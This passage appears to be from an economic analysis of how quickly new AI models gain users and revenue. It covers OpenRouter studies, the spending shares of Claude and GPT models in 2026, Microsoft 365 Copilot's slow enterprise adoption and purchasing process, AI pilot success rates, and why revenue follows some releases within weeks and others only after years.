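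Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a company that lets another supplier store its data has to notify its customers and update its contracts, and that many regulated companies found it difficult to use a model on those terms. A bank's programmers might need only a minute to switch to Fable 5 but have to wait months for permission. Anthropic later exempted eligible customers from the data storage requirement while it prepared customer-controlled storage.

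Contracts make it harder to change supplier than to change model. A company that has promised to spend a set amount with Anthropic can usually spend it on any Claude model, but moving the work to OpenAI could mean paying twice. Several business leaders told Axios in spring 2026 that their technology teams were avoiding long commitments to one model for this reason. Executives at several Wall Street banks said they were focusing on offering employees a choice of models.

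### Three releases in early 2025

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tests whether new models replace old ones or increase total use. It compares the use of competing models before and after three releases, based on daily figures for 249 models on OpenRouter from 11 January to 11 April 2025.

| New model | Release | Use of the new model | Use of competing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 February | Soon higher than that of any model in the comparison | No matching fall |
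| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February | Rapid rise | Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, others showed no obvious change |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | Rapid rise, then slower growth | No obvious change |

Use of all three models jumped at first and stabilised within a few weeks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly replaced its predecessor, while the two Gemini models seemed to add to existing use.

The evidence for replacement is stronger than the evidence for added use. Fradkin's comparison assumes that a release does not draw people to OpenRouter from elsewhere. Gemini 2.5 Pro was free there at first, with limits on use, so some people may have come for the free model or given it work they would not have paid for. Total use of OpenRouter also grew in those three months from around 50 billion to more than 250 billion tokens a day. With growth that fast, another model can lose customers to Gemini without a visible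 fall in use, because new customers take their place.

Revenue grew much less than use. Fradkin estimates that spending on OpenRouter rose from about $85,000 to just over $200,000 a day, or about 2.4-fold. Price cuts can't explain the difference, because the estimate applies April 2025 prices to the whole period. Users were probably sending more of their work to cheap or free models. They may also have been sending longer inputs, which cost less per token than outputs.

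Fradkin also found that customers did not always move to the model that was cheaper and scored higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 72.9% on a coding test called Aider polyglot and cost $1.25 per million tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 60.4% without its reasoning mode and cost $3, but remained the most used model in two popular coding apps, Cline and Roo Code. Claude may have been better at coding in ways the test didn't measure, the apps may have worked better with it, and some users may have trusted the brand. Programmers who upgraded from one Claude model to the next within weeks were evidently slower to leave Claude.

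### Frequent upgrades, one main model

Demirer and colleagues extended this work to December 2025 and added company records from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The ten most popular models on OpenRouter that December accounted for about 60% of its use. The same ten accounted for about 30% in September, and in February none of them had come out yet.

Customers moved to new models faster for some tasks than for others. In programming, the lead passed from Claude 3.5 to 3.7, and then to 4 and 4.5, immediately after each release. Users who chose models for trivia or marketing had not yet moved to the latest version of their favourite. A programmer whose agent often fails has more reason to test every new model than someone whose marketing copy is already good enough.

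The most popular developer changed too. Anthropic's share of tokens on OpenRouter peaked at 50% in early 2025, Google's reached just over 40% by the middle of the year, and xAI gained a large share in late August with Grok Code Fast 1. But xAI offered that model for free for a time, so its share of tokens overstates its share of sales.

Most customers still relied on one model at a time. On Azure, the share of companies that used more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025. Most of these companies did over 90% of their work with a single model, and Demirer and colleagues interpret their use of other models as trying out alternatives. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) reports that only 35.8% of apps on OpenRouter used two or more models in the latest month of its data, which run up to April 2026.

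Fradkin, by contrast, found heavy use of several models within the same app. The results probably differ because Fradkin looked at four popular apps with many users who could choose their own models. A company that uses a model for one main task has less need for several. When it switches, it is likely to move nearly all of its work, so a model's sales change abruptly.

### Early users who stay

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, also uses OpenRouter's records. It covers more than 100 trillion tokens, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. The records include the time, model and amount of text for each use, but not the text itself.

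Several new models that anyone could download reached wide use within weeks of release. Models from MiniMax went from no use to substantial traffic in one quarter. The gains lasted beyond the first weeks. Aubakirova and colleagues take this as a sign that developers were using the models in real products as well as testing them.

Developers also took up reasoning models faster than ChatGPT subscribers did. Reasoning models handled a negligible share of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025 and more than half by the end of the year. Only 7% of ChatGPT Plus subscribers used them daily just before GPT-5. The first figure counts tokens, so a few heavy users can account for much of it, while the second counts people, but the gap is large. Developers choose a model for a whole product, while subscribers had to choose one for each conversation.

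To measure loyalty, Aubakirova and colleagues grouped users by when they first used a model and tracked how long each group kept using it. Some early groups stayed far longer than later ones. They call this the "Glass Slipper" effect and attribute it to a close early fit between a user's needs and a model's abilities. In their explanation, someone with a task that no earlier model could do adopts the first one that can, builds a product around it and then has little reason to switch.

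The pattern could also arise because the first people to try a model tend to be its keenest users, as may have happened with the first ChatGPT Plus subscribers. Later users also had more rival models to switch to. Comparing users who have the same task and spend the same amount would help separate these explanations.

Anthropic's share of programming spending on OpenRouter is consistent with lasting loyalty to a supplier. Its models received more than 60% of that spending for most of the period, even though programmers kept replacing one Claude model with another. The share first fell below 60% in the week of 17 November 2025. By then, OpenAI's share had risen from about 2% in July to 8%.

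PitchBook's *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), a forecast for investors, argues that this kind of loyalty can outlast a lead in model quality. PitchBook expects benchmark leads to fade within about a year, but thinks Claude Code will be hard to displace because it is so deeply embedded in the systems companies use to test and release software. However, OpenAI's gains from Anthropic in summer 2026 suggest that large customers can move quickly when a rival is good enough and cheaper.

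### Customers outside the routing platforms

OpenRouter's records leave out most of the market. They exclude large coding tools such as Cursor and people who use ChatGPT and other chat apps directly. Programming and role-play make up an unusually large share of use on OpenRouter, and Demirer and colleagues describe its typical customer as a young start-up that builds apps. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that only 6.4% of the businesses that pay for AI used a routing platform in August 2026.

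OpenRouter also accounted for only a small share of spending. Its $200,000 a day in April 2025 amounts to about $73 million a year. That would be around 1% of companies' spending on API access, which Menlo Ventures, as quoted by Demirer and colleagues, estimated at $8.4 billion (presumably an annual rate) by the middle of that year. OpenRouter's users probably also change models more readily than other customers, since easy switching is one of the platform's main attractions.

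Surveys can reach companies that buy from AI developers directly or through cloud services. Menlo's surveys cover switching between suppliers, but Menlo has invested in Anthropic and would benefit if other investors believed Anthropic's customers were loyal. Its results may still be accurate, but billing records are better evidence because they show what companies paid for rather than what managers remember or intend.

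### Fable 5, Sol and Opus 5

In *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, the payments company Ramp gives figures from its records of American businesses for August 2026, about a month after Anthropic put Fable 5 back on sale. Fable 5 accounted for 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on its models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on general sale since 9 July, already accounted for 25% of OpenAI's tokens and 23% of spending on its models. The sample leans towards technology companies, so Ramp thinks Fable 5's share among all businesses was even lower.

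Ramp blames Fable 5's price, which was about twice Sol's, and concludes that its extra ability was not worth the money to most businesses. Hammond (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* that Fable 5 still accounted for only about 11% of spending on Anthropic's models in late August. By then, businesses were spending more on Claude Opus 5, a smaller and cheaper model released on 24 July, than on Fable 5.

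Businesses moved quickly to Claude Opus 5 but mostly avoided Claude Fable, which suggests that they were choosing between new models rather than being slow to notice them. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of price, because Opus 5 was also free of Fable's new data rule. Ramp's chief economist told Hammond that data rules, as well as price, had held Fable back.

Vantage's *Model index* (2026), another set of billing records, shows very different results for Fable 5. It covers spending by Vantage's customers from 1 to 14 August.

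| Model | Share of all AI spending | Developers using it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.6% | 10,570 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 28.4% | 3,224 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 12.4% | 6,809 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.3% | 13,463 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.7% | 1,813 |

Opus 5 took first place within three weeks of its release, which supports Ramp's finding. But Fable 5 received about a third of these customers' spending on Claude, compared with about a ninth at Ramp. Fable 5 users spent almost three times as much per developer as Opus 5 users, so a few companies with demanding work can greatly raise an expensive model's share.

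Ramp estimates that the top 1% of spenders account for about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses (Fortune, 2026). Any two samples that differ by a handful of these companies can therefore give very different shares for the same model.

Many customers stayed with older or cheaper models. In Ramp's figures for July, reproduced by Willison (2026), Opus 4.8 accounted for 28% of spending on Anthropic, and Opus 4.6, released in February, still accounted for 6.9%. The share of tokens handled by the most capable product lines (Opus, Fable and Sol) peaked at 53% in August and fell to 45% by September. Some businesses told Ramp that they had made cheaper models the default for all staff.

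Use of the very best models was lower still on OpenRouter. *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?*, by the investor Tunguz (2026), compares the benchmark scores of OpenRouter's most popular models with the highest score available each week. Between November 2025 and May 2026, about 84% of these popular models' tokens went to those scoring more than 10% below the best. In one week of August, six models handled 80% of the tokens. Their average price was one fortieth of Fable 5's, and they scored about 77% as high as the best model. Tunguz notes that the data exclude customers who buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and that these customers probably use the best models more.

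### Turnover compared with growth

A new model can account for most of a company's sales without raising the total. Suppose a developer earns $100 million a month from one model, then releases a second, and customers move 80% of their work to it. The table shows three possible results.

| Monthly revenue ($ million) | Same work, same cost | 50% more of the moved work | Same work, 30% cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
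| Old model | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| New model | 80 | 120 | 56 |
| Total | 100 | 140 | 76 |
| New model's share | 80% | 86% | 74% |

The new model's share of sales is roughly the same in all three cases, but total revenue is unchanged in the first, up 40% in the second and down 24% in the third.

Anthropic's recent models likewise earned far more in the third quarter of 2026 than its total revenue grew. Cape Fear Advisors report that models released in the six months to 30 September brought in over 80% of revenue. By Sacra's figures, that share amounts to at least $13.6 billion, while total revenue rose by $5.4 billion. Even if the recent models produced all of that growth, at least $8.2 billion of their sales did not raise Anthropic's revenue above its spring level.

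The 80% figure is also a loose measure of speed because it includes models released as early as April, such as Opus 4.7, which customers could have adopted well before the quarter began. Ramp's July figures suggest that the change was already far along at the start of the quarter. About 70% of the spending that Willison lists by model went to models released since April, counting Sonnet 5.

This rapid turnover coincided with slower growth. Cape Fear Advisors point out that the third quarter was the first on record in which Anthropic added less revenue than in the previous quarter, when it added $6.8 billion. Anthropic did not publish the share of recent models for earlier quarters, so it isn't clear whether customers were changing models faster than before.

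A new model can be valuable to its developer even if its sales only replace those of older models. If Anthropic had offered only its March models all summer, more of its customers would probably have left for Sol. The new models may have protected several billion dollars of revenue, but quarterly totals don't measure avoided losses.

Lower prices weaken the link between use and revenue further. The price elasticity of demand is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If it is 1, use rises just enough to keep spending the same. Demirer and colleagues estimate a short-run elasticity just above 1, using daily price differences between companies that host the same model.

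The elasticity is probably lower for the whole market. A hosting company that cuts its price wins customers from others that offer the same model, but if they all cut prices, none gains customers this way. Lower prices could therefore reduce total spending in the short run. Over time, they may also make new products worth building, an effect that can't be measured from daily price differences.

The average price that businesses paid AI developers fell from $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 to 68 cents in September, according to Ramp, partly because of price cuts and partly because businesses chose cheaper models. At the lower price, businesses would have to buy 69% more tokens for their spending to stay level. If the price elasticity of demand were 1.1, they would buy about 78% more, and their spending would rise by only about 5%. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue rose by 48% in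 the third quarter alone, so most of that growth must have come from new customers and new kinds of work.

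## Microsoft 365 Copilot and the pace of buying in large organisations

Programmers who already pay for one AI model can switch to another within days, but large organisations have taken years to buy AI for their office staff. The main example is Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Excel, Outlook and Microsoft's other office software. It drafts documents, summarises meetings and answers questions using a company's files and emails. Microsoft announced it on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4. After testing it with selected customers, Microsoft put it on general sale to large companies on 1 November at $30 a month per user.

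Few AI products have started with better access to customers than Microsoft 365 Copilot. Most large organisations already used Microsoft's office software and had long since approved the company as a supplier. Even so, less than 7% of the software's business users had a paid Copilot licence by the middle of 2026.

### Paid seats

For more than two years, Microsoft did not say how many Copilot seats, or licences for individual employees, it had sold. In August 2025, the research firm Directions on Microsoft (2025) complained that Microsoft's executives gave only figures that were hard to interpret, such as 100 million monthly users across all products called Copilot. Microsoft gave its first seat number in January 2026 (Foley, 2026), and it did not include users of the free Copilot Chat.

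| Quarter ending | Months on general sale | Paid Copilot seats | Share of business seats for Microsoft's office software |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 26 | 15 million | 3.3% |
| March 2026 | 29 | over 20 million | about 4.4% |
| June 2026 | 32 | over 30 million | about 6.5% |

The seat numbers come from Microsoft's (2026) investor calls, held a few weeks after each quarter. The company had just over 450 million business seats for its office software in January, and *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026) puts the number at 470 million by October. Many of these seats belong to small firms or to frontline workers, such as shop and factory staff, so Copilot's share among office workers in large organisations is probably higher than its share of all seats. Microsoft gave no new Copilot seat number in October, according to *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026).

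Sales sped up sharply in 2026. Microsoft sold the first 15 million seats in 26 months and the next 15 million in six. In April, Microsoft (2026) said it had added 250% more seats in the latest quarter than a year earlier. It added five million seats that quarter, which implies it added about 1.4 million in early 2025. It added another 10 million in the following quarter.

A better product may explain some of this. In the space of three quarters, users' satisfaction scores doubled and Microsoft added Cowork, an agent that carries out multi-step tasks. But Cowork went on general sale only in June, the last month of the quarter with the largest increase. Microsoft was also cutting prices. Many customers were getting 20% to 40% off, according to Foley, and a new bundle called E7 combined Copilot with security and other software for $99 a month. Customers bought millions of E7 seats in its first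 two months. Some of them may have wanted the other software more than Copilot, and others may already have had Copilot.

At the full price, 30 million seats would bring in $10.8 billion a year. If every customer had a discount of 20% to 40%, they would bring in between $6.5 billion and $8.6 billion. Anthropic's run rate rose by about $10 billion in October 2026.

### Licences and weekly use

Many employees with a paid Copilot licence rarely used it. According to IDM's *Copilot overhaul after weak global adoption*, Microsoft told staff in a leaked memo from mid-2026 that Copilot had to "earn the right to exist", and put weekly use at only 20% to 30% of paid seats. With about 20 million seats, that means 4 to 6 million people, or around 1% of Microsoft's business users.

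Microsoft (2026) described use very differently in public, saying on its July call that average weekly engagement was on a par with Outlook and Teams, which many office workers open every day. The memo and the call were only weeks apart, so they probably used different measures. If "engagement" means how much active users do, it can be high even when most licence holders aren't active. The memo's figure is the better guide to whether companies were getting value from the licences they had bought, although it is known only from press reports.

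Purchasing rules weren't the only obstacle to Copilot sales, because use was also low among customers who had already bought it. Budget approvals and legal reviews delay a purchase, but they don't stop employees who already have a licence from using the product. Holmes, in *Microsoft Offers Training Funds for Copilot AI Customers*, reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and his deputies had warned about low use at large companies that paid for Copilot.

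In Briefly's *Microsoft touts M365 Copilot momentum, claims 15M paid users*, J.P. Gownder of the research firm Forrester called the low sales disappointing, given how far Microsoft had reorganised its office business around Copilot. Jack Gold, an independent analyst, thought sales were low because businesses were still working out how to use Copilot and were reluctant to add an expense without knowing how it would help their staff. The article also cites existing contracts and their renewal dates as obstacles to sales.

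### How a large organisation buys

Even when managers want a product, buying it for thousands of people takes several steps.

Large organisations usually have to pay for Copilot from a budget set once a year. Copilot for 10,000 employees costs $3.6 million a year at full price, more than most managers can approve on their own. If a product comes out at a random point in the budget year, the average wait for the next budget is six months. Nadella said in October 2026 that IT departments typically pay for Copilot subscriptions, while other departments can pay for metered use tied to their own work (*Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026)). A department with money to spare may therefore be able to start a small metered project sooner than the IT department can buy seats for everyone.

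Security and legal staff then review the product. Copilot can search every file its user is allowed to open, including a salary list that someone shared too widely years ago and that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. A company may therefore have to correct permissions on millions of files before rolling Copilot out. In June 2024 the research firm Gartner surveyed 132 IT leaders, and about 40% said that this problem had delayed their rollout by three months or more. Lawyers also check where the supplier stores data and whether it may use the data for training.

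The next step is a pilot, a limited trial with some of the staff. The British government gave Copilot to 20,000 civil servants from October to December 2024 and published the results in June 2025, eight months after the start. Participants estimated that they saved 26 minutes a day. Such estimates are weak evidence, because people may misjudge the time they save or use it for something of little value.

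Companies also have to connect AI to their other systems and teach staff to use it. Copilot already works inside Word and Outlook, but an agent that handles customer complaints needs access to orders, payments and refund rules. In 2026 Microsoft created a division of 6,000 specialists to do this kind of work inside customers' organisations. During a year of testing the idea, Microsoft completed more than 330 projects for 164 customers. It also offered some Copilot customers money for staff training, according to Holmes.

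After a successful pilot, an organisation may still buy in stages. In October 2025, NHS England had results from a Copilot trial showing that users saved an average of 43 minutes a day. By July 2026 it was rolling the product out to 505,000 staff. Large customers often sign three-year contracts with Microsoft. They can add Copilot at any time, but some wait until renewal to negotiate a better price.

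Microsoft's own measure of speed covers only the end of this process. On the July call, Microsoft said the time from deployment to "high usage" had fallen from months to days over the past year. Nadella was counting from the purchase of a licence, although Foley took the figure as the time customers needed to buy. High usage meant more than 80% of a customer's users were active in a month, so the figure may exclude customers who never reached that level.

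Waiting six months for a budget, fixing permissions for three months, and running and evaluating a pilot for eight can take 17 months in total, or less if some of the steps overlap. An organisation that began when Copilot went on sale would have finished around April 2025. Yet only about 3% of Microsoft's business seats included Copilot at the end of 2025. The buying process can explain slow sales in the first year, but sales probably stayed slow after that because many organisations had tried the product and didn't think it was worth the price.

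### Pilots that reach regular use

Early pilots of Copilot seldom led quickly to a large purchase. In the Gartner survey of June 2024, about 60% of the IT leaders had started a pilot, but only 6% had finished one and were planning a large rollout. Copilot had been on general sale for seven months, so many of the pilots were still running.

A much more pessimistic figure became famous the next year, when news reports summarised *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally and colleagues, 2025) as showing that 95% of companies' AI pilots fail. The study came from NANDA, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that develops ways for AI agents to work together. It drew on interviews with people from 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior leaders and a review of more than 300 publicly announced AI projects.

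The 95% figure comes from AI tools built for a particular task. About 60% of organisations had considered such a tool, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into production. A tool counted as a success only if users or executives thought it had a marked and lasting effect on productivity, profit or both. Far more organisations, about 40%, reported that they had deployed a general tool such as ChatGPT or Copilot.

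The headline therefore counted organisations that had never run a pilot as if their pilots had failed. If 20% ran a pilot and 5% succeeded, then 25% of those that tried succeeded. The standard for success was also demanding, since a tool that people used every day could fail it if nobody had noticed a marked effect. The researchers measured returns six months after the pilot, but they also found that large companies took nine months or longer to get from a pilot to full use. Some projects may have counted as failures because they weren't finished.

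The sample was also small. If the 5% was based on the 52 organisations interviewed, it represents about three of them, and that result in a random sample would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 16%. The organisations were not a random sample, which adds uncertainty. NANDA also had an interest in the conclusion, because the report recommended agents that learn and work together, the kind of system NANDA was developing.

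Other surveys found that AI projects reached production much more often. Gartner asked organisations about this in late 2023. S&P Global Market Intelligence, a business research firm, asked in 2025 how many trial projects companies had dropped. Menlo Ventures asked a similar question in its November 2025 survey.

| Survey | Sample | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, late 2023 | 644 respondents in the United States, Germany and Britain | AI projects that reached production | 48%, after eight months on average |
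| NANDA, first half of 2025 | 52 interviews and 153 survey responses | Organisations with a successful task-specific tool | 5% |
| S&P Global, 2025 | Over 1,000 respondents in North America and Europe | Trial projects dropped before production | 46% |
| Menlo Ventures, November 2025 | 495 American decision-makers | AI purchases under consideration that reached production | 47%, against 25% for ordinary software |

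In the three surveys that counted projects or purchases, roughly half reached production. NANDA counted organisations and required a visible benefit, so its lower figure doesn't contradict them. Menlo's comparison suggests that companies buy AI faster than other software, but managers may remember their successes better than their abandoned trials, and Menlo has a stake in Anthropic.

None of these rates is a good guide to revenue. A project in production can have twenty users or twenty thousand, and Copilot's weekly figures show that a large purchase can lead to little use. By contrast, *The GenAI Divide* found that employees at more than 90% of the companies it surveyed used personal AI accounts for work, while only about 40% of the companies had bought an official subscription. AI developers would have recorded any payments for those accounts as consumer revenue, before the employer had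 bought anything.

### Use across businesses in 2026

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a quarter of American workplaces used AI in late 2026, according to a US Census Bureau survey tracked by Goldman Sachs economists. That share had risen by 0.4 percentage points since the bank's previous report, and was 2.3 points higher than businesses had predicted six months before. In the survey, 28.2% of workplaces expected to use AI within six months, a figure that probably includes those already using it.

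Use varied by industry and size. More than 60% of computing and publishing firms used AI, and over half of workplaces with more than 250 employees expected to use it within six months. Growth in AI use had slowed at workplaces with fewer than ten employees. Because most businesses are small, the share of firms that use AI understates the share of people who work for one. In an earlier Census study, the 18% of firms that used AI in late 2025 and early 2026 accounted for 32% of employment, according to The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*.

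In the polling company Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53% of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% said they used it daily. The Gallup and Census surveys can give different figures because a business can answer yes to the Census question when only one team uses AI, and an employee can use AI without the employer knowing.

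Financial benefits were even less common. *The state of AI in 2026*, by the consulting firm McKinsey, found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, the same share as before. Those companies may have been gaining more than a year earlier, but because their share had not grown, managers elsewhere would find it harder to justify a large purchase. According to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, companies were struggling to show what AI cost them in total, let alone what it was worth, and some had cut back on coding agents because of the bills.

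### A few heavy users

AI developers' revenue grew several times over in 2026 while the number of businesses using AI rose slowly. Both are possible because, by Ramp's estimate, 1% of business customers provide about 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses.

In a hypothetical group of 4,000 businesses, 1,000 pay for AI. Those 1,000 spend $100 million a month in total, and the ten biggest spenders spend $80 million of it.

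| Monthly spending ($ million) | At the start | Top ten double their spending | 200 more businesses start paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten | 80 | 160 | 80 |
| Other customers | 20 | 20 | 24 |
| Total | 100 | 180 | 104 |
| Share of businesses that pay | 25% | 25% | 30% |

Revenue rises by 80% when the top ten customers double their spending, but a survey of businesses shows no change in adoption. Adding 200 customers who each spend as much as the typical small customer raises adoption from 25% to 30%, a large move in such a survey, but increases revenue by only 4%.

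Anthropic's accounts fit the first case much better. Sacra estimated that Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. The company's run rate rose roughly tenfold, from $7 billion in October 2025 to $71 billion in September 2026. If the ninefold increase applies to the whole business, customers who were already paying in 2025 account for almost nine tenths of the $71 billion.

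Most of the heavy spending comes from programming. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the filing that users of Anthropic's plan for large companies who don't write code spent less than $75 a month on average. The $75 figure is well above Copilot's $30 but far below the $1,200 that Willison's month of Claude Code would have cost at API prices. The filing counts 11,900 customers that spend more than $100,000, presumably a year. A company could reach that amount with seven programmers who used Claude Code as much as Willison did, but it would need more than 110 office workers at $75 a month.

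According to the filing, Claude Cowork spread faster after its release than Claude Code had at the same stage, so office workers' low spending doesn't mean they were slow to try agents. Many Cowork users may have spent little because they had fewer long tasks to give it than programmers did, or less confidence in the results. A programmer can test whether code runs, while someone who asks for a market analysis has to check it line by line.

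Microsoft at first charged a flat fee for Copilot, so it earned nothing extra from the heaviest users. Charles Lamanna, who runs Copilot, said in June 2026 that some users gave the Cowork agent hundreds of tasks a week and that the costs could "go very high", the Miami Herald reports. Microsoft therefore decided to charge for Cowork by use, on top of the subscription. The price of a task depends on the model used, the company data retrieved, the other software operated and how long the task runs (Directions on Microsoft, 2026).

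GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding tool, had made a similar change in June, and by October customers were using more than twice as many paid credits for its agents. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, expected office customers to adopt metered pricing more slowly than programmers had, according to Millward. Nadella said that selling AI broadly to large organisations would take a decade. Both had reason to lower investors' expectations for the next few quarters, but Microsoft 365 Copilot's first three years support their forecasts.

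Spending had begun to spread beyond the very largest buyers by late 2026, when Anthropic's top five customers were increasing their spending much more slowly than its other customers. But those other customers still included thousands of companies with large bills, so this doesn't show that the typical business had started to spend much on AI.

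## Why some capability jumps earn money in weeks and others take years

OpenAI's revenue growth sped up within a month of GPT-5.6 Sol's release, while Microsoft took more than two years to sell Copilot for 3% of its business seats. The table compares these two with the other cases. Each lag runs from public release to the first visible change in revenue, or in usage where no revenue figure exists. The last column is a judgement of how likely the release is to have caused the change.

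| Release | Date | First visible movement | Lag | Size | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | Early 2023, through ChatGPT | 2 years 9 months | $28 million in all of 2022 | Low |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | February or March 2023 | 3 to 4 months | $1 billion a year by August 2023 | High |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | March to August 2023 | Weeks to months | Not separable from ChatGPT Plus | Medium |
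| Microsoft 365 Copilot | November 2023 | Early 2026 | Over 2 years | 30 million seats by June 2026 | Medium |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Cursor | June 2024 | Growth already fast | Unclear | $4 million to $48 million a year, April to October | Low |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Bolt.new | June 2024 | November 2024 | 4.5 months | $20 million a year after 8 weeks on sale | High |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | None by August 2025 | Over 11 months, if any | Too small to see | Low |
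| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 2026, through later models | About 1.5 years | $1 billion a year by September 2026 | Low |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | None before withdrawal | None measured | Too small to see | Not applicable |
| ChatGPT image generator | March 2025 | Same week | Days | App subscription revenue up 6% in a week | High |
| Claude Code with Claude 4 | May 2025 | By early August 2025 | Up to 11 weeks | Nearly $400 million a year | High for the two together |
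| GPT-5 | August 2025 | API traffic the next day | 1 day for use | Traffic doubled, total revenue on trend | High for use |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | January 2026 | 6 to 8 weeks | $9 billion to $47 billion a year by May | Medium to high |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | None | None measured | About 11% of spending on Anthropic at Ramp | Not applicable |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | July 2026 | Under a month | Run rate up over 20% in July | Medium |
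| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | October 2026 | About a month | Run rate about $7 billion above trend | Low to medium |
| Gemini Ultra, Llama 4, Claude Mythos Preview | 2024 to 2026 | None | Not measurable | Little on sale | Not applicable |

GPT-6.2 came out too recently to judge.

All the high-confidence lags are shorter than five months, but slow effects are rarely rated high-confidence even when they are real. A rise in revenue two years after a release has dozens of other possible causes, compared with only a few for a rise one month after.

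### Approval and billing

Anyone with a bank card could buy ChatGPT Plus in a minute, while a company buying Copilot for its staff needed a budget, a security review and usually a pilot. The difference between weeks and years is consistent with how long customers take to buy, but o1-preview is an exception. Millions of Plus subscribers could use the model without needing approval, yet OpenAI's revenue stayed on its previous trend.

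Large organisations can also increase their spending quickly once they are customers. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* reports that the number of companies spending over $1 million a year with Anthropic rose from 500 in February 2026 to more than 1,000 by early April. Few new customers could have completed a full purchasing process and reached that level in two months, so most of the added companies were probably existing customers that used Claude more. Purchasing approval therefore seems to delay the first purchase much more than it delays later increases in spending.

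When a better model leads existing customers to do more, revenue rises at once only if they pay by use. In early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both had much better coding agents, and revenue surged at Anthropic, which billed mostly by use. ChatGPT Plus charged a flat fee, but its revenue still had one of the fastest responses in the table because new subscribers signed up.

Metered revenue can also disappear quickly. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while Anthropic must keep paying for the computing capacity it has ordered.

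### Checking the work

Code usually takes less time to check than office work such as a legal memo. Suppose an agent saves two hours on either task before anyone checks its work. A programmer who can test the code in five minutes still saves almost two hours, while a lawyer who needs 100 minutes to check the memo saves only 20 minutes and may still miss an error.

Claude Code's quick success and Copilot's slow start in offices both fit this account. But o1-preview improved most in mathematics and programming, where answers are easiest to check, and had no visible effect on revenue. ChatGPT doesn't fit either, because people paid for it within weeks even though its factual answers often needed looking up. For many of their questions, a mistake did little harm, so they could skip the checking. Ease of checking probably matters most for work that someone else will rely on.

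### A finished product and a finished task

An AI developer that already has a suitable product can avoid the delay of building one. Claude Opus 4.5 went straight into Claude Code, which had been on general sale for six months, and Anthropic's revenue growth sped up about eight weeks later. StackBlitz had to build Bolt.new first, which accounted for most of its longer lag. But an existing product doesn't create demand. Copilot was built into Word and Outlook, and Bing had GPT-4 before ChatGPT did, yet neither quickly attracted many customers.

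The remaining difference is how much of a job the model could do. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Bolt.new could produce a working application, which earlier models could not do reliably. GPT-4.5 gave somewhat better answers to requests that GPT-4o could already handle, at about twenty times the price. GitHub Copilot is an exception, because it became a large business through code completion, which is only part of a programmer's job.

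This factor is also the easiest to misuse. If the revenue surge of early 2026 is the main evidence that coding agents crossed the threshold that You and Bye describe, the threshold can't also explain the surge. An independent test would be to measure how often a model finishes a customer's whole task and use that to predict sales before the revenue is known. The customer comments that Anthropic published with Opus 4.5 predate the surge, but they are only weak evidence.

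### When the chips run out

A developer can't sell more than its chips can serve, even if demand jumps on the day of a release. OpenAI paused ChatGPT Plus sales in 2023 because it couldn't serve more demand. Its early limits on o1-preview may also have hidden some demand for reasoning.

Anthropic ran into the same problem in 2026. It started the year with about 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, compared with OpenAI's 1.9, according to an internal OpenAI memo cited in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The gap was partly deliberate. Dario Amodei said in February that Anthropic was spending "somewhat less than some of the other players", as quoted in taekim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*.

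Usage then grew at an annualized rate of 80-fold in the first quarter, compared with the tenfold Anthropic had expected, according to AllMind's *Anthropic Chief Admits Explosive Q1 Growth Nearly Broke Computing Capacity*. Over three months, tenfold annual growth multiplies usage by about 1.8 and 80-fold growth multiplies it by about 3, so usage at the end of March was about two thirds higher than planned.

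The shortage meant slower answers and tighter limits for customers. According to LongYield's investment newsletter *Anthropic's Capacity Crisis* (2026), Anthropic lowered Claude subscribers' usage limits in late March for weekdays between 8 a.m. and 2 p.m. Eastern time. GitHub paused new Copilot sign-ups in April. The shortage went beyond these two companies. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) concluded that even record spending was not buying enough capacity to meet demand.

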